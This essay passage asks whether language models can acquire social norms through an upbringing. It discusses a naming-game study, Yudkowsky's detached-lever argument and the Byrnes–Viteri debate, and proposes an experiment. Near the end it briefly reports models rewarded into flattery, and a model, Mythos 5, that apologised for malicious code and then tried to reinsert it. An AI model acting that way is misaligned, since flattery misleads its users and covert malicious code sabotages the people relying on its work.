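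A model could pass a questionnaire about norms by knowing which acts a norm usually covers, and still apply the norm at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. A fair comparison with children would have to test how a model uses norms during an interaction.

### Models that settle on a name

The learners discussed so far had one teacher or listener at a time, but norms belong to groups. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that groups of language models can settle on a convention without anyone directing them. They used the naming game that Baronchelli had earlier studied in people, but the agents played for points and picked names from a shared list, usually of single letters. The researchers included a record of each agent's own last few rounds in its prompt, but did not tell the agent that it belonged to a larger group.

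Groups of 24 agents, running on models from Meta or Anthropic, came to use a single name, as did groups of up to 200. Some names were more likely to be adopted than others, even when agents showed no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, meaning one that appears in the group but not in its individual members.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose there are two names, J and Q, and every agent starts by choosing between them at random. After a mismatch, agents that chose J switch 40 per cent of the time, and agents that chose Q switch 50 per cent of the time. In a large group where a share p chooses J, each round then changes that share by:

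change in p = (0.5 − 0.4) × p × (1 − p)

The share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent after one round and to about 96 per cent after thirty. A researcher who asked each agent for its first choice would find no bias, because the bias is in how agents react to a mismatch. Developers who test a model one conversation at a time could miss this kind of bias.

Finally, the researchers planted agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number needed varied widely between models. In human groups, about a quarter of the members was enough.

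These names are conventions in Lewis's sense, but they are less clearly social norms. When an agent picks the wrong name, the experimenters' rules take points from both it and its partner. No agent scolds another, refuses to play with it or lowers its score as a punishment. The agents also have no temptation to cheat, unlike someone who wants to chat during a film.

Gilbert would object that conventions are already normative, because members of a group feel entitled to rebuke anyone who departs from them. Her view suggests an experiment in which a third agent watches a pair play and can give up some of its own points to penalize a player who uses the wrong name. If agents did this without being told to and without gaining from it, they would be acting somewhat like three-year-olds who correct a puppet. They might still only be imitating people, who have written a great deal about punishing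 rule-breakers.

The agents also learned less than the result suggests. Their learning was stored only in the record of recent rounds in their prompts. Deleting that record would erase it, whereas a child who has learned a greeting at nursery school still knows it after the holidays.

### The detached lever

Some writers on AI safety think that even if researchers overcame these difficulties and gave a model a patient family, playmates and years of correction, the result would be nothing like a well-brought-up child.

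Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2008 blog post, "Detached Lever Fallacy". He named it after a television story he had heard about, in which a starship captain captures an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off the bridge and takes it to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing there, because it worked only by controlling machinery elsewhere in the alien ship.

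Yudkowsky argues that children raised with love and kindness tend to become kind because evolution has given them brains that respond that way. A machine would not necessarily respond as they do, though people assume it would. A brain needs more built-in machinery to respond to its upbringing than to develop the same way regardless, so the influence of upbringing is no evidence that a child's mind starts out blank. Turing compared a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook, but a machine would need a good deal built in before it could respond to its upbringing as a child does.

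There is evidence that the same upbringing affects different learners differently. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. For nine months they treated the two as much alike as they could. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and to respond to many spoken phrases, but she never learned to speak. Children also differ from one another in how they respond to the same treatment. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on a course that taught parents to manage young boys with serious behaviour problems. Boys who showed little guilt or empathy responded as well as the others to rewards, but less well to time-outs.

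The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar case in a debate with Scott Viteri. Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training matters more than design and that AI safety researchers should try to be good parents. Byrnes asks what happens if a loving family raises a rock, and answers that "it just sits there". Viteri objects that a rock is not an AI, so Byrnes proposes a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. This program is an AI with a loving family, but it learns only chess.

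Byrnes points out that most children play with each other because they want to, not because anyone makes them. A learner without such a drive would not have a human childhood even if a human family raised it. If programmers give it the drive, then its built-in nature explains much of how it develops.

He also argues that a system trained only to predict what it sees and hears wouldn't even use language as a child does. It would learn that people say "I'm hungry" when *they* are hungry. If it had a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help predict what others will say. Similarly, a mother's disapproving frown would be just one more thing to predict, and the system would have no reason to prefer that she smile. Babies who become upset when an adult's face goes blank evidently have such a reason.

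### What human text might supply

Viteri accepts that a programmer has to build something in, but thinks it could be as little as a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and learns from it. He also thinks that playing with others is useful, so a capable learner would take it up without a special drive. He expects capable minds to end up with similar ideas and similar values, since values are made of ideas and large civilisations have to cooperate. The claim about values is the weakest part of his case. A con man understands kindness and uses that understanding to choose his victims, so having the idea of kindness is not enough to make someone kind. Viteri also expects that a fast machine could become dangerous well before any pressure to cooperate had made it kind.

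Reinforcement learning offers a more direct answer, because a developer can turn a frown into a low reward, and frowns will then change what the model does. Byrnes replies that an environment doesn't train anything until someone specifies how events in it become rewards or losses. Whoever decides that a frown counts against the model, and by how much, is doing part of what evolution did for children. That person can also get it wrong, as developers did when they rewarded flattery.

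The best reply to Yudkowsky depends on a kind of model that didn't exist in 2008, one pre-trained on human writing. The people who wrote that text had the social drives in question, and they repeatedly described how someone behaves after a scolding, a kindness or a betrayal. A model that has learned to continue such descriptions already has something for upbringing to act on. This would explain why 80 well-written answers could noticeably change GPT-3's replies on sensitive topics, and why models give in more readily when they have something social to lose in a simulated meeting.

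Byrnes thinks it reasonable to expect a system trained to imitate children to behave like a child, but he says this differs from giving a system a childhood, since no child starts by reading the internet. He is right that the two differ, but that doesn't settle whether a model trained this way would respond to an upbringing, which is what matters for teaching it norms.

However, human text is an uneven substitute for evolution. It describes people who feel remorse, people who fake it and people who feel none, and a model learns to continue text about all of them. A child feels distress at a cold stare whatever character she takes herself to be, but a model needs later training to favour one kind of character over the others. That training can fail, as it did when Mythos 5 apologised for its malicious code and then tried to add it again.

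### An experiment that could decide

To test whether text can substitute for social drives, researchers could train three models. They would pre-train the first on ordinary human writing. For the second, they would replace passages about praise, blame, shame and punishment with other text, as far as possible. They would train the third on the same filtered text but also give it a built-in reward for signs of approval and a penalty for signs of disapproval, as a crude stand-in for a social drive. The first two would get no rewards and would continue to learn only by prediction.

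Each learner would then join a group that upholds an invented norm and reacts to what its members do. A copy of each would go through the same number of exchanges, but with reactions recorded from another learner's sessions, so that they had nothing to do with the copy's own conduct. This controls for simply hearing about the norm. The effect of upbringing is then:

effect = score after reactions to its own conduct − score after recorded reactions

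Researchers should score the learner's conduct rather than its answers to questions about the norm. Once the group stopped reacting, they would check whether the learner still followed the norm when breaking it would help with a task, followed it in new situations, and objected when someone else broke it. The table shows the results each side should expect.

| Learner | If drives have to be built in | If human text can supply them |
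|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | little or no effect | clear effect |
| Filtered text | little or no effect | little or no effect |
| Filtered text and built-in reward | clear effect | clear effect |

The two views disagree only about the learner with ordinary text, but the other two learners are needed to interpret its result. If the learner with filtered text did just as well, the social content of ordinary text could not explain the result. If even the learner with the built-in reward showed no effect, the experiment would support neither view, because the norm might have been too hard to learn. Stöpler and colleagues' untrained speaker collapsed into nonsense, which shows how easily such an experiment can fail. All three learners would therefore have to speak equally well before the upbringing began. That would be difficult to arrange for the learner with filtered text, because so much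 of what people write is about how they treat one another.
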